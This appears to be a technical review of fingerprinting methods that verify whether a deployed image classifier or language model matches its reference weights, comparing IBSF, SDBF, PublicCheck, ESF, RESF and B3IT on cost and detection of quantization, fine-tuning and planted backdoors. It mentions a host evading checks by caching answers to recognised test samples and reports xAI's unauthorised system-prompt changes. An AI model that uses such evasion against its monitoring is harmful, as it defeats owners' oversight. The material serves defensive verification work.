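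MiSentry's results differ most between the two comparisons, with nearly 90% in one and 20.8% in the other, where it fell behind *PublicCheck*. Its samples depend on which modified models the tester puts in the collection, and its entropy limit keeps them away from many-way ties. Either could make its results vary more across settings than those of a method that aims only for a tie.

SDBF outperformed IBSF by 3.6 percentage points in the independent test, close to the 2.3 points in the SDBF paper. By the formula, that saves an owner one query out of eight.

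## What the search costs as models grow

Saving one query out of eight is worth little if the samples take days to find. At every check, the owner pays the host's normal price for one ordinary prediction per query. The owner runs the search when making the fingerprint, and finding one sample can take thousands of passes through the reference model.

### When the search becomes a repeated cost

The owner can avoid repeating the search only if the samples can be reused. A host who recognises a sample as a test can store the original answer, change the model, and return the stored answer the next time. Wang and colleagues therefore use disposable samples. In their experiments, each check uses about seven samples, so regular checks need a large pool. The owner also has to search again after every legitimate update to the model.

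With disposable samples, the search time for one check is the number of samples it needs multiplied by the time to find each one. A more sensitive method needs fewer samples, so it saves search time as well as queries.

*PublicCheck* also requires training an autoencoder once. The training doesn't use the classifier's weights, so an owner who updates the classifier can probably keep the autoencoder.

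### Counting the passes in each step

The objectives of IBSF and SDBF depend only on the model's class probabilities or logits. Each step of the search runs the image forward through the network to get these, then backward to find how the objective changes with each pixel. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one, so a step takes about as much as two forward passes, regardless of the number of classes.

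The 2019 gradient method does more work in each step. As He and colleagues set out the algorithm, the owner has to:

1. run the image through the model;
2. differentiate the probability of one class with respect to the chosen weights;
3. square the entries of that gradient and add them up;
4. differentiate the sum with respect to every pixel;
5. repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other class, and add up the results.

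If the chosen weights are in the last layer, step 2 takes little compute because it goes back only to that layer. Step 4 still has to go back through the whole network to reach the pixels, so a model with N classes needs about N + 1 passes per iteration, which is 11 for ten classes and 1,001 for a thousand. Over 1,000 iterations, a thousand-class model would need about a million passes, compared with 2,000 for a boundary objective.

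The count is higher still if the sensitivity covers all the weights. Step 2 then also goes back through the whole network, and step 4 has to differentiate through both the prediction and that first backward pass. Each class takes several passes, and the software has to keep the intermediate results of both calculations in memory.

The owner can avoid much of this work for the last layer. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the owner can add up the squared gradients for all the classes first and differentiate once. With the earlier formula for the last layer, S = ‖h‖²(Q + Q² − 2R), the owner can skip even the first differentiation. One forward pass gives h and the probabilities, and one backward pass then gives the slope for every pixel. In principle, an owner could run the 2019 search on the last layer with about as much computation as a boundary search. The large measured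 difference comes from the published procedure, and would be hard to avoid only if the owner wanted to include earlier layers.

The boundary objectives are also easier to batch, because they don't use weight gradients. A graphics card works most efficiently on many images at once, but standard deep-learning software adds up the weight gradients of all the images in a batch. The gradient method needs a separate weight gradient for each image, so the owner has to process the images one at a time or use special tools that keep the gradients separate.

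### Measured time and memory

Bai and colleagues measured the time and memory three methods need to generate one sample on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They ran the official code for the 2019 method. Each cell gives seconds, then gigabytes.

| Model | Parameters | Image size | IBSF | 2019 gradient method | *PublicCheck* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.27 million | 32 × 32 | 0.17 s, 0.07 GB | 1.32 s, 0.81 GB | 0.69 s, 0.89 GB |
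| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 32 × 32 | 0.21 s, 0.17 GB | 1.48 s, 1.25 GB | 0.71 s, 0.91 GB |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 32 × 32 | 0.52 s, 0.24 GB | 3.71 s, 2.87 GB | 0.77 s, 1.47 GB |
| DenseNet121 | 8.0 million | not stated | 1.57 s, 0.37 GB | 73.14 s, 3.11 GB | 4.71 s, 2.25 GB |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 224 × 224 | 3.91 s, 0.82 GB | 141.36 s, 7.06 GB | 17.12 s, 4.21 GB |
| ResNet152 | 58.2 million | 224 × 224 | 4.82 s, 1.12 GB | 152.44 s, 9.21 GB | 17.24 s, 4.39 GB |
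| ViT-L-32 | 306.5 million | 224 × 224 | 8.41 s, 3.41 GB | 193.21 s, 14.2 GB | 18.12 s, 5.63 GB |

At these speeds, 1,000 samples for ViT-L-32, the largest model, take about 2.3 hours with IBSF, 5 hours with *PublicCheck* and 54 hours with the gradient method. The gradient figure could be too low because Bai and colleagues used neuron coverage to select only ten of every hundred gradient-based candidates. If their timings are per candidate rather than per selected sample, the 1,000 samples would take about 540 hours.

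Wang and colleagues report a much larger gap: *PublicCheck* cut the time from 300 seconds to one. Their figure for *PublicCheck* is close to the roughly 0.7 seconds that Bai and colleagues measured on small images, but their figure for the older approach is at least 80 times the one in the table. Counting the discarded candidates would explain only a factor of ten. Both groups found *PublicCheck* faster, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

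The differences between the methods grow once the number of samples per check is included. Suppose the owner of ViT-L-32 runs one check a day with disposable samples. The average flip rates reported by Hoque and colleagues imply that each check would need 34 samples from the gradient method, 14 from *PublicCheck* or 8 from IBSF. A year of checks would then take 28 days of computing with the gradient method, 26 hours with *PublicCheck* and 7 hours with IBSF. Those flip rates come from other models, so these times are only a rough guide, but IBSF would still be the fastest even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

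Bai and colleagues claim that SDBF is more efficient and more sensitive than earlier methods. Its objective needs no weight gradient, so a step should take about as much computation as a step of IBSF. If the search takes a similar number of steps, 1,000 samples for ViT-L-32 would again take about 2.3 hours. This is an estimate from the operation count, not a measurement. The search took slightly longer on the adversarially trained models than on ordinary ones.

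### Parameters, pixels and classes

ResNet50 appears in the table twice, which helps separate the causes of the growth. The second version has only 9% more parameters, but its images have 49 times as many pixels, and it distinguishes 1,000 classes instead of ten. On the second version, IBSF takes 7.5 times as long and the gradient method 38 times as long.

For IBSF, most of the increase probably comes from the larger images. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so larger images require more computation but no more parameters. The number of classes affects only the last layer, which accounts for little of the computation. The time may grow less than 49-fold because small images leave much of the graphics card idle.

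Larger images slow the gradient method by the same factor, so dividing 38 by 7.5 leaves a factor of about five that image size doesn't explain. This is probably due to the number of classes, assuming each search took as many steps on the larger images as on the smaller ones.

A factor of five is still far less than the operation count implies. At ten classes, the published procedure should take about 5.5 times as many passes as IBSF, and the measured times differ by a factor of seven to eight. At 1,000 classes, the passes should differ by a factor of about 500, but the times for the three models with 224 × 224 images differ by factors of only 23 to 36. This may be because the official code combines the classes before it differentiates, or because the searches stop well before the step limit.

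Parameter count has a weaker effect on time. ResNet18 has 41 times as many parameters as ResNet20, but IBSF takes only 24% longer on it. All three models with small images take roughly 0.01 seconds per layer, so depth predicts the time better than parameter count does. Among the models with large images, ViT-L-32 has 12 times as many parameters as ResNet50, but IBSF takes 2.2 times as long on it and the gradient method takes 1.4 times as long.

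The gradient method's time may increase only slightly because most of it is spent on work that doesn't depend on network size. For the three models with 224 × 224 images, the method takes almost exactly 96 seconds plus 11.5 times IBSF's time. The fixed 96 seconds may be spent on calculations for the 1,000 classes in the last layer. Three models are too few to establish this, and DenseNet121 doesn't fit the pattern. Its parameter count matches a 1,000-class version, and Bai and colleagues use it with ImageNet elsewhere, but all three methods ran much faster on it than on the other large-image models.

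*PublicCheck*'s time barely changes with the classifier. On large images, it rises by only 6% from ResNet50 to ViT-L-32, but it rises by a factor of 22 from the small-image version of ResNet50 to the large-image version. Rebuilding the images probably takes most of the time. Bai and colleagues trained their own image generator for the small images and used a larger ready-made one for ImageNet, so the 22-fold increase reflects both the image size and the change of generator.

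Memory use depends more on the number of parameters. IBSF needs 4.2 times as much memory for ViT-L-32 as for ResNet50 at the same image size, and ViT-L-32's weights alone take up 1.2 GB at 32 bits each. For the largest models, memory may therefore run out before the search becomes too slow.

### What changes with language models

A model with 7 billion parameters is 23 times the size of ViT-L-32. At two bytes per entry, its weights take 14 GB, and one gradient with respect to all of them takes another 14 GB. The 28 GB total is more memory than the RTX 3090 has, and it doesn't include the intermediate results that the second differentiation requires.

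The classes in a language model are tokens, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 100,000. For these models, the published procedure would need over 100,000 passes per step, even for the last layer alone. The closed formula for S still works and needs only one forward pass, but it may add little to the information in the token probabilities. Most language models rescale h to a roughly constant length before the last layer, so ‖h‖² varies little between prompts and S is highest when two tokens are equally likely. For the last layer of such a model, the gradient objective and a boundary objective would favour nearly the same prompts.

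Text also rules out the small steps that all the image searches rely on. A language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers, and the owner can differentiate an objective with respect to those numbers. But a slightly changed embedding usually matches no token, and replacing it with the nearest real token can undo the step or move the prompt far past the boundary.

The owner can search for a sensitive prompt by swapping one token at a time and testing the result. A ten-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about a million possible single swaps, so testing them all takes about a million forward passes per search step. Each swap also makes the margin between the model's top two outputs jump. An image search can take smaller steps as it approaches a tie, but a prompt search has to find a near-tie among the possible token sequences.

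### Shortcuts and what they give up

The oldest shortcut, used in the 2019 method, is to compute sensitivity for the last layer only. In ViT-L-32, that layer has about 1 million of the 306.5 million parameters, so the objective leaves out 99.7% of them.

Another way to reduce the work is to combine the classes at random. Give each class a random sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. If gᵢ is the weight gradient of output i, then

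E[‖Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ‖²] = Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² = S,

because the products of different gradients average to zero. The owner can estimate S by differentiating one signed sum of the outputs, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The estimate is noisy, so the owner has to average several draws or accept a less reliable direction for each step. It also doesn't reduce the 14 GB needed for a full gradient.

A surrogate score, such as the size of the logits in SDBF, avoids computing the weight gradient, and later methods for prompts use other surrogates. These scores don't directly measure sensitivity to the weights, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the output will change much when the weights do.

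Running fewer steps saves time with any method, but the search may end before the samples are sensitive enough. *FBI* (2022) describes a test of the official code for the 2019 method on ImageNet models, with 200 iterations instead of up to 1,000. Twenty samples per model could not distinguish the original from a copy with 16-bit weights, or from a copy that applied JPEG compression to its inputs. He and colleagues had recommended about eight samples based on their small-image experiments. This was a hard test, because storing weights at 16 bits typically changes each one by less than 0.05%. The test also combined a shorter search with larger models, so it can't separate their effects. Still, it shows that results on small images are a poor basis for choosing the number of samples on ImageNet.

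*FBI* avoids the pixel search by choosing among ordinary images. It needed at most two queries to tell the same models from their variants, and it failed only on five of 35 models, when their last layer had been pruned. But the tester knew the possible variants in advance and could choose images that separated them. Ordinary images are much worse at detecting changes the owner hasn't anticipated.

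Sampling replaces gradients with repeated trials. *PublicCheck* does this by searching over an autoencoder's codes, which can have as few as 20 numbers for handwritten digits. Using these codes keeps the number of trials manageable but restricts the search to images that the autoencoder can produce. For prompts, a tester can try many candidates and keep those that come close to a tie. A tester who has only API access pays for each trial.

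## 2025: sensitive prompts for language models whose weights are known

An unchanged image classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so a single changed label is evidence of tampering. A language model usually computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the reference model begins its answer to a prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Two draws differ 54% of the time, so an owner who compared single answers would reject an intact model more often than not.

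At temperature zero the model always outputs its most likely token, so the old test works again if the service offers that setting and behaves consistently. With ordinary sampling, the owner has to compare how often each answer occurs.

### Comparing distributions of answers

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin make this comparison with a two-sample test. They collect completions from a reference model and from the service, then count the positions at which two completions have the same token. If completions from different samples agree less than completions from the same sample, the two output distributions probably differ. To see how large a gap can arise by chance, they repeat the calculation on pairs of samples both drawn from the reference model.

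With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to four of Meta's Llama models at nine commercial providers in summer 2024. Of the 31 combinations of provider and model they tested, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

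Their prompts were ordinary fragments of Wikipedia articles. Later tests with ordinary prompts were worse at detecting mild quantization. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the same kind of test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-positive rate. Zhu and colleagues compared three tests, and none reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B.

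*DiFR* (2025) contrasts such tests with checks that fix the random seed, so that a trusted copy of the model should sample the same tokens. For these checks, the host must share the seed or accept one. An owner who can't rely on the host to do so can instead look for prompts whose output distribution shifts a lot when the weights change a little. Two methods published in 2025 by overlapping teams, ESF and RESF, use the reference model's weights to find such prompts.

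### ESF: prompts that lengthen the last hidden vector

The 2019 method maximises a gradient-based sensitivity, which takes a great deal of memory for a model with billions of weights. Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting (*ESF*; Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this sensitivity with a quantity that the model computes anyway.

The last layer turns a vector h into one logit per token, z = Wh + b. The gradient of each logit with respect to W contains a copy of h and zeros elsewhere. With V tokens in the vocabulary, there are V copies, so

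‖∂z/∂W‖ = √V · ‖h‖.

V is fixed, so the sensitivity of the logits to the last layer's weights is proportional to the length of h. The owner can search for prompts with a long h using one forward and one backward pass per step, without computing any weight gradients.

To justify using only the last layer, Bai and colleagues prove that the sensitivities of any two layers stay within constant factors of each other. But if each layer can halve or double a signal, the upper and lower bounds on their ratio differ by a factor of about a trillion over twenty layers. Their corollary, that any increase in one layer's sensitivity raises the whole model's, follows only if the increase is larger than this gap.

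The experiments give the shortcut better support. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the gradient norms of the last layer, the last three layers and the whole model rose together during a search. Bai and colleagues also made prompts by maximising the full gradient and compared them with the shortcut's prompts on five models they had backdoored by retraining the last three layers. With one prompt, the full-gradient method detected between 2 and 15 percentage points more of the changes, and with five prompts the difference was at most 0.4 points. Since this backdoor changed only late layers, the comparison doesn't show how much less the shortcut would detect if a change were confined to early ones.

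A more serious omission is that ‖h‖ doesn't depend on the token probabilities. A formula from Chauvin and colleagues shows why they matter. If a small change to the weights shifts the logit of token i by δᵢ, the strength of the evidence that each sampled token provides is proportional to

(1/T²) Σᵢ pᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)²,

where T is the temperature, pᵢ is the token's probability and δ̄ is the average shift weighted by those probabilities. Lengthening h makes the shifts larger. But if one token has almost all the probability, the sum is close to zero whatever the shifts are. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the sum is p(1 − p)(δ₁ − δ₂)². The factor p(1 − p) also made the 2019 measure peak at the decision boundary. At 99% certainty, h would have to be about five times as long as at an even split to give equally strong evidence.

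### Choosing the prompts and reaching a verdict

For each model, Bai and colleagues generated 2,500 prompts and kept the 500 with the longest h. To choose several prompts for a check, they started with a random one and repeatedly added the prompt whose h was farthest from those already chosen. A change ΔW to the last layer shifts the logits by ΔW·h, so two prompts with nearly the same h respond to nearly the same changes. Neuron coverage has a similar purpose in the 2019 method.

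On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, two randomly chosen prompts detected the backdoor in the last three layers 61.6% of the time, while two prompts selected by distance detected it 88.2% of the time. Two independent prompts, each with the measured one-prompt rate of 47.6%, would detect it 72.5% of the time, so the prompts in a selected pair complement each other.

The tester can check the deployed model using only its text replies. For each prompt, the owner records the reference model's 50 most likely first tokens. The tester sends the prompt once, splits the reply into tokens with the model's tokenizer, and flags the model if the first token isn't in the recorded set. If the tester uses several prompts, a mismatch on any one of them is enough to flag the model.

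If the host samples only from the 50 most likely tokens, as many services do by default or on request, an unchanged model cannot fail this test. A changed model fails with a probability equal to the share of its sampling distribution outside the recorded set. An 8-bit copy of Qwen-2.5-7B failed 43.4% of the time, so on these prompts rounding the weights moved over two-fifths of the sampled probability to tokens that the original model ranked below 50th. A shift that large would be very unusual on an ordinary prompt with one or two obvious continuations. The search probably finds prompts for which many tokens are almost equally likely, so that small changes to the model reorder them.

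The guarantee against false positives no longer holds when the host samples from more tokens than the owner assumed. Bai and colleagues tested a host that samples from up to 100 tokens and reported false-positive rates of 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. The rate should rise with more prompts, not fall, because any one prompt can raise the alarm. If each prompt has an 11.2% chance of a false alarm, five independent prompts should have a 45% chance. The two figures may be swapped, since a 2.8% rate per prompt would give 13% for five, close to the reported 11.2%. Until someone repeats the measurement, an owner should plan for the higher rate.

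Another result from the same experiment is hard to explain. For the backdoor in the last three layers, detection with one prompt rose from 47.8% to 98.2% as the number of tokens the host sampled from fell from 100 to ten. If the recorded set stays at 50 tokens, a changed model's ten most likely tokens should fall inside it more often than its less likely ones, so detection should drop. The increase would make sense if the recorded sets had shrunk along with the sampling range, but the paper describes them as fixed.

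### RESF: a surrogate for the Kullback–Leibler divergence

In Regularized Entropy-Sensitive Fingerprinting (RESF), the owner sends each prompt many times. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, set up the check as a choice between two hypotheses: the deployed weights equal the reference weights θ₀, or they equal θ₀ + Δ for some unknown Δ. They look for prompts that maximise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' token distributions,

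D = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where p(y) is the probability of token y under the reference model and q(y) its probability under the deployed one. D determines how many queries the owner needs. For a fixed false-positive rate, the missing rate of the best possible test falls roughly as e^(−nD) after n queries. Getting it down to 1% takes about 92 queries at D = 0.05 and about nine at D = 0.5.

The owner doesn't know Δ, so Hu and colleagues expand D for small changes. The first-order term vanishes, because D is at its minimum when nothing has changed, which leaves

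D ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the log-probabilities respond to each weight. If Δ is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected value of D is proportional to the trace of F:

tr F = Σ ‖∇p(y)‖² / p(y).

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Computing the trace directly takes one such gradient for every token in the vocabulary. Hu and colleagues avoid this by using the entropy of the distribution, H = −Σ p(y) log p(y). Entropy is a single number, so it has a single weight gradient, and they prove that

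tr F ≥ ‖∇H‖² / (log V)².

A prompt with a large entropy gradient must therefore have a large trace. The proof relies on the claim that |1 + log p(y)| never exceeds log V, which is false for very unlikely tokens. The inequality survives, though. All the probabilities add up to one, so their gradients cancel, and subtracting a suitable constant from log p(y) gives a tighter relation:

‖∇H‖² ≤ Var(log p) · tr F.

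Var(log p) is the variance of the log-probability over tokens drawn from p, and it is below (log V)² for any realistic vocabulary.

### Where the surrogate fails

The tighter relation also shows that a large trace doesn't guarantee a large entropy gradient. If every token has the same probability, entropy is at its maximum and log p(y) has no variance, so ∇H is zero however strongly the individual probabilities depend on the weights. ∇H is also very close to zero when two tokens share nearly all the probability equally.

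A two-token model shows how the surrogate differs from the true quantity. Let u be the difference between the two logits and p the probability of the more likely token. The Fisher information about u is p(1 − p), and the slope of the entropy with respect to u has magnitude u · p(1 − p).

| Probability of the top token | Fisher information | Size of the entropy slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
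| 60% | 0.240 | 0.097 |
| 82% | 0.148 | 0.224 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.140 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.045 |

The surrogate is highest when the top token has a probability of about 82%, where the Fisher information is a little under 60% of its value at a tie. A search that follows the entropy gradient will therefore move away from ties, which are the best inputs in this example and in the formula from Chauvin and colleagues. The loss of Fisher information is moderate as long as the search stops near 82%. Above 82%, both the surrogate and the Fisher information fall, so the surrogate steers the search away from prompts that the model answers with near certainty.

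### The entropy penalty

RESF doesn't stop at 82%, because its full objective subtracts a multiple of the entropy:

J = ‖∇H‖ − λH.

The penalty favours prompts for which one token is much more likely than the rest, the opposite of the entropy objective in IBSF. Hu and colleagues want the intact model to give nearly the same answer every time, so that random variation isn't mistaken for tampering. They claim that the probability of an intact model returning anything other than its top token is at most H/log V.

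This bound is wrong. If two tokens are equally likely, H is log 2, or 0.69. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the bound gives 5.8%, but the true probability is 50%. The proof assumes that the worst case is when the unlikely tokens share their probability evenly, but for a given entropy that is the best case. A correct bound is 1 − e^(−H), which gives exactly 50% here. Low entropy still limits false alarms, but when H is small, the correct bound is about twelve times the claimed one.

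The penalty also has a drawback, since it moves prompts further towards the bottom of the table, but it still seems to help in practice. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen-2.5-0.5B by retraining all its weights. One prompt detected the backdoor 64.3% of the time when they only maximised the entropy gradient, 42.9% when they only minimised entropy, and 89.4% when they did both. This may be because their decision rule reacts quickly to an unexpected token, which stands out more when the intact model is predictable.

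The search starts from 20 random tokens and adjusts their embeddings freely for 500 steps. It then uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient for 200 steps to turn the result into real text. This algorithm uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps and keeps the ones that score well.

### Telling tampering from a change of temperature

A host can change the token distribution without touching the weights by changing the temperature, and RESF is designed to allow for this. The owner records the reference model's token probabilities at a temperature of 0.7, keeping only tokens with a probability above 1%. The tester then sends the prompt up to 100 times, looks only at the first token of each reply, and applies two rules.

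Rule E flags tampering if a token outside the recorded set appears too early. For example, if such tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% under the reference model, the rule flags tampering when one appears in the first 11 replies, because an intact model would produce one that early only about 1% of the time.

Starting at the 30th reply, Rule P compares each token's observed frequency with its recorded probability. Lowering the temperature turns each recorded probability pᵢ into one proportional to pᵢ^β, with β above 1. Halving it from 0.7 to 0.35 gives β = 2, which turns 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%. The tester finds the β that best fits the replies, then applies Pearson's chi-squared test, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. A large total means that no temperature fits the replies.

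Since the tester may check the results up to 71 times, each check gets 1/71 of the permitted 5% false-positive rate. With three recorded tokens, this raises the threshold from 6.0 to 14.5. The correction keeps false alarms rare, but small shifts may go unnoticed within 100 replies.

Fitting β can also hide a change in the model when only two tokens are compared. If the recorded probabilities are 80% and 20%, any split that gives the first token more than 80% can be matched by some β above 1, so Rule P can't distinguish such a change from a lower temperature. An exact tie doesn't have this problem, since two equal probabilities stay equal at every temperature. The entropy penalty removes ties and leaves few tokens above 1%, so it probably makes the problem more common.

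### Detection rates and the hardest changes

Both teams tested the same five models or close equivalents: Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 ordinary instructions, or on a version of that set in which 10% of the examples carried a backdoor trigger. The fine-tuning updated all the weights, only the last three layers, or only a LoRA adapter, which adds a pair of small matrices to each of several layers and leaves the original weights fixed. Both teams also quantized each model to 4 and 8 bits.

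The table shows the average detection rate over the five models with one prompt, and the lowest rate for any of them with five.

| Change to the model | ESF, one prompt | ESF, five prompts, lowest | RESF, one prompt | RESF, five prompts, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 92.6% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.99% |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 69.7% | 100% | 65.2% | 99.99% |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 67.1% | 99.8% | 42.1% | 97.78% |
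| Backdoor, all weights | 93.2% | 100% | 82.9% | 99.99% |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 71.3% | 99.6% | 67.5% | 99.99% |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 74.1% | 99.8% | 42.0% | 96.39% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 70.4% | 99.6% | 75.8% | 99.99% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 55.2% | 99.2% | 60.0% | 97.03% |

On average, 8-bit quantization was the hardest change for ESF to detect, though retraining the last three layers of the smallest Qwen model was nearly as hard, with a detection rate of 45.6% using one prompt. For RESF, LoRA was clearly the hardest, followed by 8-bit quantization. Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. With one prompt, ESF detected replacements from a different family at least 99.8% of the time and those from the same family at least 66.6% of the time. However, its published grid lists one pair of LLaMA models at 83.4% and another at 91.4%.

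RESF detects fine-tuned models at lower rates than ESF, which is surprising because it can use up to 100 queries per prompt while ESF uses one. The tampering may have differed in strength between the two studies, and ESF benefits from assuming that the host samples from at most 50 tokens. Neither paper tests its method against the other.

RESF's false-positive rate was between 0.24% and 1.52% with one prompt and between 0.01% and 0.54% with five. It reached 2.12% when the host raised the temperature to 1.0, because unlikely tokens then appear more often and trigger Rule E. Hu and colleagues don't state how they combine the results from five prompts. If any one prompt could raise the alarm, a false-positive rate of 1.52% per prompt would grow to about 7% with five, but they report 0.54%. Detection of LoRA fine-tuning on Mistral rose from 32% with one prompt to 97.8% with five, whereas that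 rule would give 85% if the prompts were independent. Pooling the evidence from all five prompts could improve both rates at once, but an owner would need the exact rule to reproduce them.

The most informative baseline in the RESF paper applies the same decision rules to unoptimised prompts. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, these detected 14% to 24% of the backdoored copies, compared with 42% to 89% for optimised prompts, so optimising the prompts accounts for much of the performance. Hu and colleagues also adapted the 2019 gradient method and *PublicCheck* by treating the top token as a class label, and both did slightly worse than the unoptimised prompts in almost every case. Those methods were designed for fixed labels, so beating them shows little about how RESF compares with a distribution test such as the one by Gao and colleagues.

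### What the two methods need

Both methods need the reference model's weights to find prompts but only text from the deployed model to check it, so they can be used with services that withhold probabilities. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers listed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* returned no log-probabilities, and two more returned them for a single token.

The methods differ more in the time and memory they need. On two NVIDIA H20 graphics cards, ESF took 24 seconds and 6 GB of memory to make one candidate prompt for the smallest model, and 299 seconds and 66 GB for LLaMA-3-8B. Maximising the full gradient took about three to four times as long. Bai and colleagues kept only one candidate in five, so making the full pool of 500 prompts for LLaMA-3-8B with ESF would take almost nine days. RESF still needs a weight gradient and a second differentiation, and has to process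 prompts one at a time. It took about eight hours to make 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion parameters, or 288 seconds each, compared with 103 to 147 seconds per candidate for ESF on models of that size.

ESF's advantage grows once monitoring begins. A five-prompt check takes five queries with ESF and up to 500 with RESF. An intact model will normally use all 500, because the RESF test stops early only when it raises an alarm. But RESF can allow for a lower temperature and use changes in the probabilities of tokens it has already recorded, while ESF reacts only to tokens outside its set.

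Both methods use the model's weights to search for prompts, so neither helps a customer of a closed model. Chauvin and colleagues make this objection to ESF, and it also applies to RESF.

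## 2026: near-tied prompts for language models behind an API

Chauvin and colleagues designed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) for customers who can't see a model's weights or output probabilities. The tester sends a service very short prompts at temperature zero and keeps the few that don't always get the same first token. These prompts are called border inputs, because two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, for the most likely first token. Later, the tester checks whether the border inputs still get the same mix of first tokens. As in any test that starts from a live service, the reference model is whichever model was answering when monitoring began.

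### Changes that reached customers in 2025

Chauvin and colleagues motivate their work with incidents at two companies. The first is xAI, whose chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI blamed incidents in February and May 2025 on unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a service adds to each user's message. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the May change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also admitted that whoever made the change had bypassed its code review, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

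In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. The Grok team traced this to an update on 7 July that restored deprecated instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In a post quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the team also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

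xAI attributed all three incidents to the instructions given to the model, not to its weights. B3IT compares outputs, so it can detect changes to either. But these changes affected the reply bot on X, where users can't set the temperature, and a tester monitoring xAI's API might not have detected them.

The other company is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer inputs. A load-balancing change on 29 August increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second bug sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so an English answer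 could contain Thai characters. The third came from a compiler and could remove the most probable token from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open its investigation until late that month and deployed the first routing fix on 4 September. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

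A small daily test might also have missed the routing error. In the field, B3IT uses 15 queries per check. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the chance that at least one query reaches a misconfigured server is 11%, if the service routes each query independently. In the worst hour the chance was 93%, but only about two or three of the 15 queries would have reached such a server, and some of their answers could have been normal. B3IT is better suited to detecting a change that affects every request.

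### Comparing log-probabilities or whole replies

Some of the same researchers had already built a cheaper test for services that return log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely first tokens, depending on how many the service returns.

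The recorded values vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the tester can't just check whether they are equal. Instead, the tester collects ten responses at each of two times and averages the log-probability of each token. If a token is missing from a response, the tester gives it the lowest value in that response. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages,

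S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens seen. To find out whether S is unusually large, the tester shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups of ten many times and counts how often the random groups differ by at least as much.

Model Equality Testing, the two-sample test by Gao and colleagues, needs only text. It uses the number of matching tokens to compute the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, whose square is

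E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are replies from one model, y and y′ are replies from the other, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token.

*AgentProv* (2026) uses the same discrepancy for models that act by calling tools. Its k is 1 if two observations come from the same test template and the model chose the same option, and 0 otherwise, so the squared discrepancy is the sum of squared differences between the two models' choice frequencies. Zhu and colleagues' test instead needs a local copy of the reference model. As *DiFR* describes it, the tester takes one reply from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, and finds where the service's reply ranks among them. If the two models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be uniformly distributed.

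Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare such tests on small changes. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it (with or without LoRA), pruning its weights or adding random noise to them. The mildest fine-tuned copy was trained for one step on a single conversation. The table gives results for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. AUC is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

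| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

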